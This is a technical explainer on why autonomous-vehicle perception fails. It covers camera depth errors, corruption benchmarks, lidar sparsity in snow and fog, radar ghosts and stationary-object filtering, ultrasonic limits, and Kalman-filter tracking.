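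A wrong label can cause a larger error. A child 1.10 metres tall at 50 metres is 22 pixels high in the image, and software that mistakes the child for a 1.70-metre adult estimates the distance as 77 metres. Errors in the measured image height matter more at longer distances, because one pixel changes the distance estimate by about Z²/(fH). For the 1.60-metre person, that is 0.4 metres at a distance of 25 metres, 1.6 metres at 50 and 6.3 metres at 100. Blur or fog that hides the exact position of a person's feet or head therefore causes larger distance errors when the person is far away.

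Software can also estimate an object's distance from the point where it touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 30 pixels below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by 0.2 degrees under braking, the feet appear 3.5 pixels higher in the image, and software that does not correct for the dip calculates a distance of almost 57 metres.

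Neural networks can learn such relationships and combine them with motion between frames and overlapping camera views to estimate distance. They still depend on regularities such as the usual size of a car, so their distance estimates can be wrong when an object is unusual or an image is damaged, even if they detect the object.

Some BEV detectors, such as BEVDet, first estimate a depth for every part of the image and use it to place features on the grid. Others, such as DETR3D, start from candidate positions in space and collect the image features that belong to each. Xie and colleagues found that detectors with a separate depth estimate were more fragile. In artificial darkness, one version of BEVDet kept 29% of its NDS, while DETR3D kept 66%. Depth errors were also largest in snow and darkness, where the detectors that rely on depth estimates lost the most performance. BEVDet and DETR3D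 aren't directly comparable, because BEVDet used much smaller images and less suitable pretraining. Better pretraining raised the share of NDS that a larger version of BEVDet kept in darkness from 29% to 37%, still far below DETR3D.

### What corruption benchmarks measure

A corruption benchmark is a set of test images with controlled artificial damage. The labels stay the same, so researchers can measure how much of its score on undamaged images a detector keeps. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) established this method for object detectors, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities. The detector Faster R-CNN kept about 50% of its score on everyday photographs and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with many small objects.

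Michaelis and colleagues also expanded the training set with copies of its images restyled with the textures of paintings. On corrupted street scenes, the detector then kept 47% of its clean-image accuracy, up from 33%, with almost no loss on clean images. It had apparently relied too much on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy.

RoboBEV, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, extended this approach to cars with six cameras. It has eight types of corruption at three severities, and the team used it to test 30 camera-only models. "Lost cameras" means two, four or five of the six cameras deliver nothing, and "lost frames" means images drop out at random. The table shows the share of their clean NDS that four of these models kept, averaged over the severities.

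| Corruption | DETR3D | BEVFormer (base) | BEVDet (r50) | SOLOFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 95% | 81% | 68% | 80% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 65% | 83% |
| Fewer colour levels | 75% | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| Lost cameras | 68% | 61% | 66% | 71% |
| Darkness | 66% | 49% | 29% | 49% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 55% | 68% |
| Lost frames | 62% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 17% | 26% |

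A higher score on clean images only partly carried over to damaged ones. BEVFormer scored 22% higher than DETR3D on clean images but only about 4% higher on average on damaged images, and it scored lower than DETR3D in snow and darkness. The amount of change in an image also doesn't predict how far the score drops. Motion blur barely changed the distribution of brightness values but caused large drops, whereas fog and excess brightness changed it much more and caused the smallest drops.

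These detectors are several years old, but newer ones show the same general pattern. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as the damage worsened. Newer benchmarks also cover more of the camera's own problems. *DRIVE-C* (2026) has 12 corruption types at five severities, including glare, lens occlusion, overexposure and underexposure.

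RoboBEV limits the severity of its image corruptions so that they do not destroy performance entirely. Its averages therefore provide little evidence about how detectors perform when the image contains no usable information.

### Artificial damage and real weather

Artificial fog and rain may differ from real weather, which would make these score losses a poor predictor of performance on the road. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's results on artificially damaged Cityscapes images with its results on ACDC, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

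Models' average scores on artificially damaged images and on images from real conditions had a correlation of 0.76, so models that coped well with one generally coped well with the other. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. The artificial versions of fog and darkness are therefore unreliable even for ranking models. Even a high correlation would not show that artificial and real conditions lower scores by the same amount.

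The retraining experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests the same for darkness. A single-camera detector trained on daytime images scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 on real night images. Training with artificially damaged images raised the night score to 0.125, which closed only about an eighth of the gap between day and night.

Tests on real images avoid the problem of realism but are harder to control. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. The table shows the average precision lost in each condition by YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather.

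| Condition | Cars | Buses | Trucks | People | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Rain | 6% | 52% | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Snow | 0% | 58% | 38% | 10% | 24% |
| Night | 22% | 78% | 91% | 35% | 54% |

YOLO11m's mean score was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Fog can't have helped it, so the ACDC images must be easier in some other way, and the losses in the table mix the effect of weather with differences in place, camera and traffic. Some samples are also small, with only 22 trucks in the night images and 23 buses in the fog images. Faster R-CNN lost 50% at night in the 2026 test, but 28% in the 2019 tests by Michaelis and colleagues, where day and night images both came from BDD100K. The two studies used different scoring rules, but part of the larger loss probably comes from the change of dataset.

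YOLO11m found 36% of the labelled people at night and 55% in clear daylight. The share of its detections that were correct hardly changed (74% at night, 75% in daylight), and its calibration error was slightly lower at night. Darkness thus mainly caused the detector to miss people, and the confidence scores of the remaining detections did not reflect these misses.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false detections result from lowering the score threshold to recover such misses. They set the threshold of another YOLO detector on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. In fog, rain, snow and sand, thresholds set for each condition met the same limit with only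 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. Changing the threshold may therefore be practical for some bad weather, but not for darkness.

Better evidence will need more data. The fog, rain, snow and sand images came from DAWN, which has only 1,027 images. *UniDA3D* (2026) notes that multi-camera images with 3D labels that cover several kinds of extreme conditions are rare. Real-world tests support the conclusion that darkness is a serious weakness, but the percentages from any one benchmark, artificial or real, should not be applied directly to a car.

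### Detecting a stop sign in time

A detector that eventually finds an object may still find it too late. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the stopping distance as their criterion. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a road friction coefficient μ, it is

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × μ)

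A car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient μ = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (μ = 0.25), assuming a reaction time of one second. One driving-simulator study varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, and partly hid or altered a stop sign. The average score of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within the dry stopping distance of the sign.

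Fog and the height of the sun had the strongest effects among the weather settings. With an altered sign, dense fog and a low sun, the average score was 0.02 at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was 11 to 12 metres away. In clear weather, a parked ambulance that hid part of the sign delayed detection until the car was about 13.5 metres away. With the same ambulance in simulated rain, detection came at 11 to 12 metres. The study compared this with the stopping distance on a dry road, but a car on a wet road would need about twice that distance to stop.

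Two drives with a real car produced similar failures when a person stood in front of part of the sign. At 40 km/h, the score was near zero for all five detectors at the stopping distance of 19 metres. At 16 km/h, the score rose to 0.85, fell to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and then recovered.

The study provides weaker evidence about glare. Its glare scenario placed the simulated sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which is closer to dusk than to direct sunlight. The altered sign scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance, the same as under a high sun. The simulator also simplifies weather and omits motion blur, and the detectors were trained on general photographs instead of driving data. Glare is still a practical concern, and US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

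### Lane lines, work zones and traffic lights

Lane lines are thin, often worn and frequently hidden by other vehicles, so a lane detector must learn to fill in gaps. This can also make it continue a line along a tar seam, a tyre mark or the edge of a shadow. Where a road crew has ground off old markings, the mark left behind may be more visible than the new paint when the road is wet. Even small errors in direction matter, because a line that is wrong by 2 degrees is off by a metre 30 metres ahead.

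In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested lane detectors on 14 such misleading patterns in simulated scenes. On average, accuracy fell by 5.3% and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by 10.5%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.2%. These losses are smaller than those of object detectors at night, but in further simulations the patterns led OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to make wrong decisions that ended in crashes. Training on difficult examples improved the lane detectors by only 4.2%.

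Work zones combine several of these problems. *WZPlanner* (2026) notes that lanes shift, a shoulder may become a lane, and detours may be missing from the map, and it calls safe navigation there an open problem. Construction zones have led to recalls at Waymo. They are also rare in training data. nuScenes contains only 19 driven sequences with work zones, according to *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024).

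Ghosh and colleagues labelled cones, drums, barriers, workers and other objects in 7,416 images of work zones from 18 US cities. Two open-vocabulary detectors reached an average precision (AP) of 2.9% and 4.2% on these images. A conventional detector trained on the new data reached about 30%, but only 13% to 16% on small objects, which include distant cones. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, so these figures don't cover work zones at night or in rain.

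Temporary signs are even more varied. The dataset contains 62 kinds of graphics and 360 different texts, some of which make sense only together with another sign. In one sequence, a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" as a truck passes, so a correct detection becomes wrong within seconds. A camera may also detect a sign meant for an intersecting road, a problem that *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021) lists among the limits of camera-based detection.

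A camera has to identify the colour of a traffic light from only a few pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lamp 30 centimetres wide appears 6 pixels wide at a distance of 50 metres. If the sun is low behind the signal, sunlight can saturate those pixels and make red look white, while a shorter exposure may leave the lamp too dark to stand out. If the sun is low behind the car, sunlight can reflect off the lenses and make unlit lamps appear lit. When the colour is unclear, the detector can use the position of the bright lamp in the housing, unless several lamps look equally bright.

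## How lidar, radar and ultrasonic detection fail

Darkness causes camera detectors to miss many people, but it hardly affects lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors, which emit their own signals and measure the echoes. But if an object absorbs the signal or deflects it, the sensor records nothing there. If the signal hits a snowflake or bounces off a wall on the way, the sensor records something in the wrong place. A learned detector then interprets these measurements, and unfamiliar input causes the same kinds of problems for it as for a camera detector.

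### Why lidar points thin out with distance

A lidar detector receives a cloud of points, each with a position and an echo strength. Many detectors first sort the points into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars). A neural network then summarises the points in each occupied cell and predicts objects from the pattern of cells. Others work on the points directly. All recognise an object mainly by its shape, so they need enough points to outline it.

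Lidar beams leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gaps between them grow with distance. If neighbouring measurements are Δv apart vertically and Δh apart horizontally, both in radians, the number of points on an object of height H and width W at distance Z is roughly

N = HW / (Z² Δv Δh)

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, list the spacing of the Ouster OS1-64, a lidar with 64 beams, as 0.52 degrees vertically and about 0.17 degrees horizontally. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, this gives:

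| Distance | Vertical gap | Horizontal gap | Points on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 cm | 6 cm | about 79 |
| 80 m | 73 cm | 24 cm | about 5 |

When a pedestrian is four times as far away, a lidar scan puts a sixteenth as many points on them. If that leaves only five, the points could just as well come from a post or a bush. A lidar with half as many beams over the same field of view would put only two or three points on the pedestrian. Detectors often merge several consecutive scans to get more points, but this smears anything that moves.

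Yang and Bos used recordings of snowy roads to analyse which properties of a car and its surroundings best predicted whether five lidar detectors would find it. The number of lidar points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40% to 50% of the predictive weight, while the amount of falling snow accounted for almost none.

### Weak echoes, stray echoes and blind zones

A lidar pulse passes through fog twice, on the way to the object and back. The share of light that survives a round trip to distance d is e^(−2αd), where α measures how strongly the fog weakens the light. With α = 0.02 per metre, as in the camera example, 14% survives at 50 metres and less than 2% at 100 metres. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back. If this echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar may miss the object and record a false point in the fog near the car.

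Raindrops and snowflakes appear in lidar data as isolated points. Spray is harder to filter out because the cloud of water behind a lorry can be as large as a vehicle and travel at the same speed as the traffic. A detector may report the spray as a ghost vehicle.

The strength of a lidar echo also depends on the object's surface. A black car that reflects 10% of the laser light returns an eighth as much as a white one that reflects 80%. Since the echo weakens with the square of the distance, a sensor that can just measure the white surface at 200 metres can measure the black one only up to about 70 metres. A shiny surface at an angle deflects most of the pulse away from the sensor. A window or puddle can also redirect the pulse to another object, which the lidar then places behind the glass or below the road. Retroreflective signs and number plates return so much light that they can overload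 the receiver and surround themselves with false points in the data.

Lidar also has blind zones close to the car. The lowest beam of the OS1-64 points 16.6 degrees below horizontal. If the sensor sits on a roof 1.9 metres above the road, this beam reaches the ground 6.4 metres away, and the sensor can't see a 40-centimetre-high person lying on the road closer than about 5 metres. Manufacturers can cover this zone with extra lidars lower on the car. A blind zone of this kind played a part in the 2023 crash of a Cruise robotaxi.

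### What Robo3D measured

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the lidar counterpart of the camera corruption benchmarks. It adds eight kinds of simulated damage, each at three severities, to recordings from existing driving datasets. For fog, it calculates the echoes from the object and from the fog and keeps the stronger one. The "missing echoes" test deletes 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles and bicycles to imitate dark paint. The missing-beams test removes between a quarter and three quarters of the beams, as dirt or insects on the sensor might. The "different sensor" test removes whole beams and then half of the remaining points.

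The table shows the share of its original score that each of three detectors kept, averaged over the severities. KITTI (an older German dataset), nuScenes and the Waymo dataset use different scoring rules, so the shares are only roughly comparable between datasets.

| Simulated damage | PointPillars (KITTI) | PV-RCNN (KITTI) | CenterPoint (nuScenes) | CenterPoint (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 100% | 101% | 99% | 99% |
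| Interference from other lidars | 90% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| Missing echoes | 82% | 87% | 70% | 90% |
| Missing beams | 78% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| Vibration | 71% | 75% | 86% | 68% |
| Fog | 69% | 77% | 79% | 68% |
| Snow | 54% | 72% | 69% | 92% |
| Different sensor | 56% | 66% | 46% | 69% |

Wet ground has almost no effect on lidar object detection because it removes points from the road rather than from cars. It does affect networks that label every point, one of which lost 14% of its score. A car that relies on lidar to locate the road surface may therefore have a problem on wet roads that object-detection scores don't show.

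The change of sensor is among the most damaging tests in every column. This matters because a manufacturer may replace its lidar with a cheaper model or use different ones on different cars. The detector has learned what a car looks like at a particular density of points, so it does worse on a thinner point cloud, even though a person could still recognise most of the nearby objects in it. The size of the drop also depends on the type of detector. PointRCNN, which works on individual points, kept 78% of its KITTI score in this test, compared with 56% for PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns.

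Kong and colleagues trained detectors on randomly thinned copies of the data to make them less sensitive to point density, but this reduced CenterPoint's average error under corruption by only about 1%. The missing-echoes test probably understates the effect on cars, since pedestrians kept all their points and still counted towards the average. The benchmark also applies only one kind of damage at a time, whereas a lidar on a winter road may have dirt on its cover while snow is falling.

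Later studies have added more types of corruption and more real weather. A second benchmark, also called KITTI-C, has 27 types of corruption for lidar and cameras. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* combines its rain, fog and sunlight tests with 442 samples of real fog. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained PV-RCNN on simulated snow and tested it on real snow. The simulated scans improved detection most when the training data also included real snow scans.

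More varied training data can cause its own problems. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that training a single network on a mixture of weather types led to conflicts between improvements for different types and to unstable performance. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that methods for cleaning up or adapting to damaged lidar data often help little when the point cloud is heavily damaged.

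### Lidar in real snow

Robo3D's snow scores range from 54% to 92%, too wide a range to show clearly how well lidar works in snow. Yang and Bos studied this with two sets of real recordings. One, WADS-3D, was recorded in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan and contains 30,104 labelled cars. Snowflakes make up as much as 28% of the points in a scan. The other, CADC, was recorded in Canada with a 32-beam lidar.

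In both datasets, the five detectors became more accurate as snowfall got heavier. Falling snow did some harm on WADS-3D, where filtering out the snowflakes raised average precision by an average of 6.7%, but filtering made little difference on CADC. Accuracy still rose with snowfall after the filtering, mainly because the detectors missed fewer cars.

This is probably because cars in the heavy-snow recordings returned more lidar points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car enlarges it and turns shiny paint into a matt white surface, which sends more laser light back to the sensor. They have not yet tested this directly. The study covers only cars, so the result wouldn't extend to pedestrians, and neither would the explanation, because pedestrians don't collect snow in the same way.

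One study found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but it merged recordings from different lidars, so the change of sensor may account for part of the drop. Simulations such as Robo3D's model snow in the air but not on the cars. Neither kind of test justifies a single figure for how much snow reduces lidar detection.

Degraded lidar can still be valuable in bad weather. *RAF* added lidar to CRN, a detector that combines camera and radar, and average precision in bad weather rose from 41.5% to 66.4%.

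### How radar turns echoes into points

Car radars usually operate at about 77 GHz. The waves are roughly 4 millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog barely weakens them. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) describes how the sensor sends out a series of waves with rising frequency, receives the echoes with several antennas, and calculates a grid of distance, angle and radial velocity. Most cells in the grid contain only noise, so the software keeps those that are clearly stronger than their neighbours as the radar's points.

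This step can cause a miss before the detector runs. A person standing next to a lorry returns a much weaker echo than the lorry, and the software may discard the person's echo. The detector never receives the discarded cells, so training it on the remaining points cannot recover them.

The remaining radar points are sparse and imprecise in angle. The two radars in the tests by Kraus and colleagues produced about 820 points per frame, compared with tens of thousands in a typical lidar scan. They could separate objects whose distances from the radar differed by 15 centimetres, but objects at the same distance had to be at least 1.8 degrees apart, which is 0.6 metres at 20 metres away and 2.5 metres at 80. Two pedestrians side by side at 80 metres can therefore appear as one object.

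The radars can often use velocity to separate objects, because they can distinguish velocities that differ by less than 0.1 metres per second. They can therefore tell a walking person from a parked car even at the same distance and angle. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, this advantage disappears when the car and everything around it have stopped, such as in a traffic jam. All the velocities are then the same, so the radar separates objects much less well.

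### Ghosts behind walls and in the road

Radar waves are much longer than light waves, so many surfaces that scatter light act like mirrors for radar. Walls, parked cars and guardrails can reflect an object's echo to the sensor along a longer path, which makes the sensor calculate the wrong position for the object.

As an example, take a pedestrian 20 metres straight ahead of the radar and a smooth wall parallel to the road, 6 metres to the right. The pedestrian's mirror image lies 12 metres to the right of them and 23.3 metres from the sensor. The signal can reach the pedestrian directly or via the wall, and return by either route:

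| Path of the signal | Where the radar places the object |
|---|---|
| Direct both ways | 20 m away, straight ahead (correct) |
| Out via the wall, back directly | 21.7 m away, straight ahead |
| Out directly, back via the wall | 21.7 m away, behind the wall |
| Via the wall both ways | 23.3 m away, behind the wall |

A map or a lidar that shows the wall can help rule out the ghosts behind it. The ghost straight ahead is harder to dismiss because it lies on the open road, close to a real person, and moves much as a person would.

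Kraus and colleagues made radar recordings of pedestrians and cyclists near reflective surfaces in 21 settings. They labelled by hand the ghosts, which are points that appear where there is no object because the signal bounced off a surface. They then trained detectors without the ghost labels. Ghosts caused around 40% to 60% of the false detections. The most common source was a signal that bounced off the surface on its way to the person and returned directly to the sensor, which accounted for up to 37%.

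Detectors trained to recognise ghosts as a separate class reached an average precision of only about 55% on ghosts, and their average precision on real pedestrians and cyclists fell from 87% to about 80%. The detectors also depended heavily on velocity. Without it, the F1 score of a network that labelled individual points fell from about 95% to 60% for real objects and to 15% or less for ghosts.

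These figures probably overstate how often ghosts occur in ordinary driving, since the researchers chose settings where reflections were likely and kept the test car stationary. Extra reflections can also be useful, because a signal that bounces along the road under the car in front can reveal the car ahead of it, which a camera cannot see.

Other radars and the weather can also disturb the signal. *Automotive Radar Sensors*, an online reference guide, notes that two cars' radar signals can overlap in time and frequency. This can raise the noise level and hide weak echoes, or create false ones. Radar is more resistant to weather than cameras and lidar, but the guide cites measurements in which raindrops produced false points, mainly at short range and in heavy rain.

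### Why radar may ignore a stopped vehicle

Most radar echoes on a road come from things that are not in the car's way, such as signs, guardrails, bridges and manhole covers, so a car that braked for every echo would be unusable. Because a conventional radar does not measure height, a bridge above the lane and a lorry parked in it can produce similar echoes.

The Doppler effect offers an easy way out. To a radar on a moving car, everything stationary seems to approach at a speed that depends only on the car's own speed and the angle. Texas Instruments (2024) gives the relation in a design guide for a radar that monitors a car's blind spots:

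v_r = v_s cos(θ + α)

Here v_r is the radial speed, v_s is the speed of the sensor, θ is the angle to the object and α is the angle at which the sensor is mounted. All stationary points lie on this one curve, so the software can remove them with a few calculations and no training data. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, a forward-facing radar would measure:

| Object | Closing speed | On the curve? |
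|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, 30 degrees to the side | 26 m/s | Yes |
| Bridge straight ahead | 30 m/s | Yes |
| Car ahead driving at 25 m/s | 5 m/s | No |
| Stopped lorry straight ahead | 30 m/s | Yes |

A radar filter that removes stationary clutter and keeps moving cars also removes a stopped lorry. A pedestrian crossing straight ahead also looks stationary, apart from the swing of their arms and legs, because radar's Doppler measurement detects only movement towards or away from the sensor.

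This filter is sensible in a blind-spot monitor, which warns of overtaking traffic, but it can be dangerous in a radar that has to keep a car from hitting what is in front of it. The Texas Instruments design makes the filter optional and can keep the removed points in a separate list. Even without the filter, according to Kraus and colleagues, moving objects are more likely than stationary ones to pass the strength test that selects the radar's points, because fewer other echoes share their velocity.

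A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 shows how hard it can be for driver-assistance systems to handle stopped vehicles. A Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged was following another vehicle. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated from 21 to 31 mph and hit the truck.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that the car's system detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact, when the truck was less than 7 metres away. The automatic emergency brake, which required the radar and camera to agree, did not activate. Tesla told investigators that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The camera data were unavailable, and the report does not establish that the radar had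 filtered out the truck, so the crash is evidence that stationary objects are hard to detect, but not that radar filtering is the cause.

### What 4D imaging radar has changed

4D radars also measure height, so they can distinguish a bridge from a stopped lorry if their vertical resolution is fine enough. This reduces the need to discard stationary points. Cvijetic's *Perceiving with Confidence* describes another alternative, an NVIDIA neural network that learns to tell moving objects from several kinds of stationary ones.

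4D radars produce a three-dimensional point cloud, so engineers can feed it to a lidar detector such as PointPillars. *ESAFusion* (2026) explains that this works poorly without changes because radar points are sparser and noisier than lidar points. Detectors designed for radar address these problems. For example, RadarPillars learns which of the sparse points to combine, and MAFF-Net learns to suppress noise. Radar detectors still generally perform worse than lidar detectors.

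*Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) attributes the remaining gap to sparse points and the narrow field of view of a single radar. It uses two radars, which also lets the software calculate the crossing pedestrian's full velocity, because each radar measures the pedestrian's speed along a slightly different line.

However, the method needs very accurate measurements. If the radars are 1.5 metres apart and a pedestrian 40 metres ahead walks sideways at 1.3 metres per second, the pedestrian's movement changes the difference between the two readings by only 0.05 metres per second. An error of that size could make a person standing still appear to be walking.

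Radar's main advantage is still its performance in bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which several vehicles share their sensor data. Replacing degraded lidar with 4D radar substantially improved results in fog and rain, in tests that simulated both the radar data and the damage to the lidar. The researchers also tested their method on real recordings from trucks, but the size of the gain in real fog remains uncertain.

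As of late 2026, 4D radar has made it more practical to keep stationary objects in the data and to detect objects from radar alone. It still produces ghost detections because of its wavelength, and its point clouds are too sparse to replace lidar in clear weather.

### Ultrasonic sensors

Ultrasonic sensors in cars typically work at around 50 kHz. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes sensors that reach up to 2 metres for parking and others that cover 2 to 5 metres for detecting kerbs and nearby obstacles. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, so these sensors are useful only at low speed.

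The distance calculation depends on the speed of sound, which changes with air temperature. If the software assumes 5°C when the air is at 25°C, it underestimates a distance of 2 metres by about 7 centimetres. A thermometer only partly solves this. *A deep learning approach for direction of arrival estimation* (2022) points out that the temperature varies between the sensors and along the path of the sound, for example near a warm engine.

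An echo at a single ultrasonic sensor could come from anywhere on an arc in front of the bumper, so the software compares the echoes at several sensors to locate the object. A smooth surface at an angle can reflect the sound away from all of them, and thick clothing or foam can absorb it. Thin poles return weak echoes. Air brakes and other cars' sensors can create false echoes. Mud, ice or snow on the sensor can block the sound completely.

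Traditional systems compare the strength of an echo with a threshold, but researchers have also trained neural networks on the whole signal. *Capsule Neural Network based Height Classification using Low-Cost Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors* (Pöpperl, Gulagundi and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classifies obstacles by height to determine whether a car can drive over them. Its four classes were divided at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres. The network was right 99.6% of the time with the full signal and 90.6% with only the strength of the echo, which is all that car sensors usually provide.

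Pöpperl and colleagues varied the ground and the temperature, but every scene was stationary, with objects 0.5 to 2.5 metres away. They also shuffled the measurements before splitting them into training and test sets, so almost identical echoes from the same object could appear in both. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the network would classify an unfamiliar kerb from a moving car.

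In *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion*, Das, Paul and colleagues (2024) combined six rear ultrasonic sensors with a wide-angle reversing camera. A network converted both inputs into a top-down grid and marked the cells that contained obstacles. The table shows the average position error for ultrasound alone, and the recall over grid cells for the camera alone and for both together.

| Obstacle | Position error, ultrasound | Recall, camera | Recall, both |
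|---|---|---|---|
| Round pillar | 0.08 m | 0% | 86% |
| Pedestrian dummy | 0.40 m | 47% | 96% |
| Car | 0.44 m | 100% | 99% |
| Bicycle | 1.04 m | 0% | 90% |
| Vegetation | 1.14 m | 13% | 100% |
| Cardboard box | 2.06 m | 56% | 79% |
| Crate of bottles | 2.50 m | 99% | 99% |

Ultrasound had a range of less than 4.5 metres, so an error of 2 metres or more means that it barely located the object on its own. It did best on the round pillar, which the camera missed completely, because the pillar is hard and reflects some sound back whatever the angle. Overall, recall rose from 52% with the camera alone to 94% with both sensors.

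The improvement is large, but the dataset has only 35 scenes, and the researchers used only eight of them for testing. Because there are eight kinds of obstacle, a single recording may account for most of the result for one kind. The car was also reversing at no more than 8 km/h.

There is little public evidence on ultrasonic detection. Das and colleagues found no suitable public dataset, so they made their own. Both their study and that of Pöpperl and colleagues involved employees of Valeo, which makes the sensors. *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation of 3D Ultrasound Data* (2026) was one of the first attempts to label three-dimensional data from ultrasound travelling through air. It reached a recall of 63% on a small dataset.

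Published descriptions of ultrasound even disagree about how well it works in bad weather. *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation of 3D Ultrasound Data* presents it as dependable in fog, dust and rain, whereas Das and colleagues list bad weather among its weaknesses. A corruption benchmark like Robo3D could help settle the question.

### Which conditions affect which sensors

The table rates how much each condition typically degrades detection. The ratings for ultrasound and dirty sensors are based mostly on how the sensors work, because few measurements exist.

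| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Severe | None | None | None |
| Low sun | Severe | Slight | None | None |
| Dense fog | Severe | Severe | Slight | Slight |
| Heavy rain and spray | Moderate to severe | Moderate to severe | Slight (false points at short range) | Moderate |
| Falling snow | Severe | Slight to severe | Slight | Moderate |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Severe | Severe | Moderate | Severe |
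| Object 80 m away | Moderate (few pixels) | Severe (few points) | Moderate (coarse angle) | Out of range |
| Dark or shiny surface | Slight | Moderate to severe | Slight | Slight |
| Soft or angled surface | None | Slight | Moderate | Severe |
| Walls and guardrails | None | Slight | Severe (ghosts) | Moderate |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | Slight | Slight | Severe if filtered out | Out of range at speed |
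| Signals from other cars' sensors | None | Slight | Moderate | Moderate |

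## How detection errors spread through tracking

A car with object-level fusion rarely acts on a single detection. Its tracker compares each new set of detections with the existing tracks, often ten or more times a second. The tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections and discard an isolated false detection, but it can also turn a brief detection error into a lasting tracking error.

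Most trackers of this kind use a Kalman filter, which stores an estimate of each object's state and the uncertainty of that estimate. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter that won the 2019 nuScenes tracking challenge. Kalman filters are still in use. *Foundation4D* (2026), for example, uses one to build tracks from recorded driving data.

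### Predicting where each object will be

For each track, the filter stores a state μ, which includes the object's position, size, heading and velocity, and a matrix Σ that describes the uncertainty. At each time step, it first predicts the new state:

μ̂ = Aμ

Σ̂ = AΣAᵀ + Q

The matrix A moves the object's estimated position forward at its current velocity, and Q adds uncertainty because the object may speed up, slow down or turn.

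After a missed detection, the tracker has only this prediction. If a pedestrian's estimated speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the predicted position is half a metre off after one second without a detection. Velocity errors often come from earlier position errors. If one detection is 20 centimetres too far left and the next, a tenth of a second later, is 20 centimetres too far right, the pedestrian appears to have moved at an extra 4 metres per second. The filter needs several detections to smooth out most of this error. *RobMOT* (2024) found that noise in detected positions makes the tracks of hidden objects drift.

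A wrong class can also make a tracker predict an object's motion incorrectly, because many trackers use different motion models for different classes. The open-source driving software Autoware reduces this problem by running its pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel, according to its *multi_object_tracker* documentation. The track can then continue when the label changes between pedestrian and bicycle.

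### Matching detections to tracks

The tracker next has to decide which detection belongs to which track. For a detection o, it calculates

S = HΣ̂Hᵀ + R

m = √((o − Hμ̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (o − Hμ̂))

H selects the parts of the state that the detector measures, and R describes the detector's usual errors. The result m is the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between detection and prediction relative to the expected error. The tracker allows a match only if m is below a threshold, a test called gating.

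If a tracker predicts a pedestrian's position along one axis with a standard error of 0.3 metres, and the detector measures it with a standard error of 0.4 metres, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 metres. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the tracker accepts detections up to 1.5 metres from the prediction.

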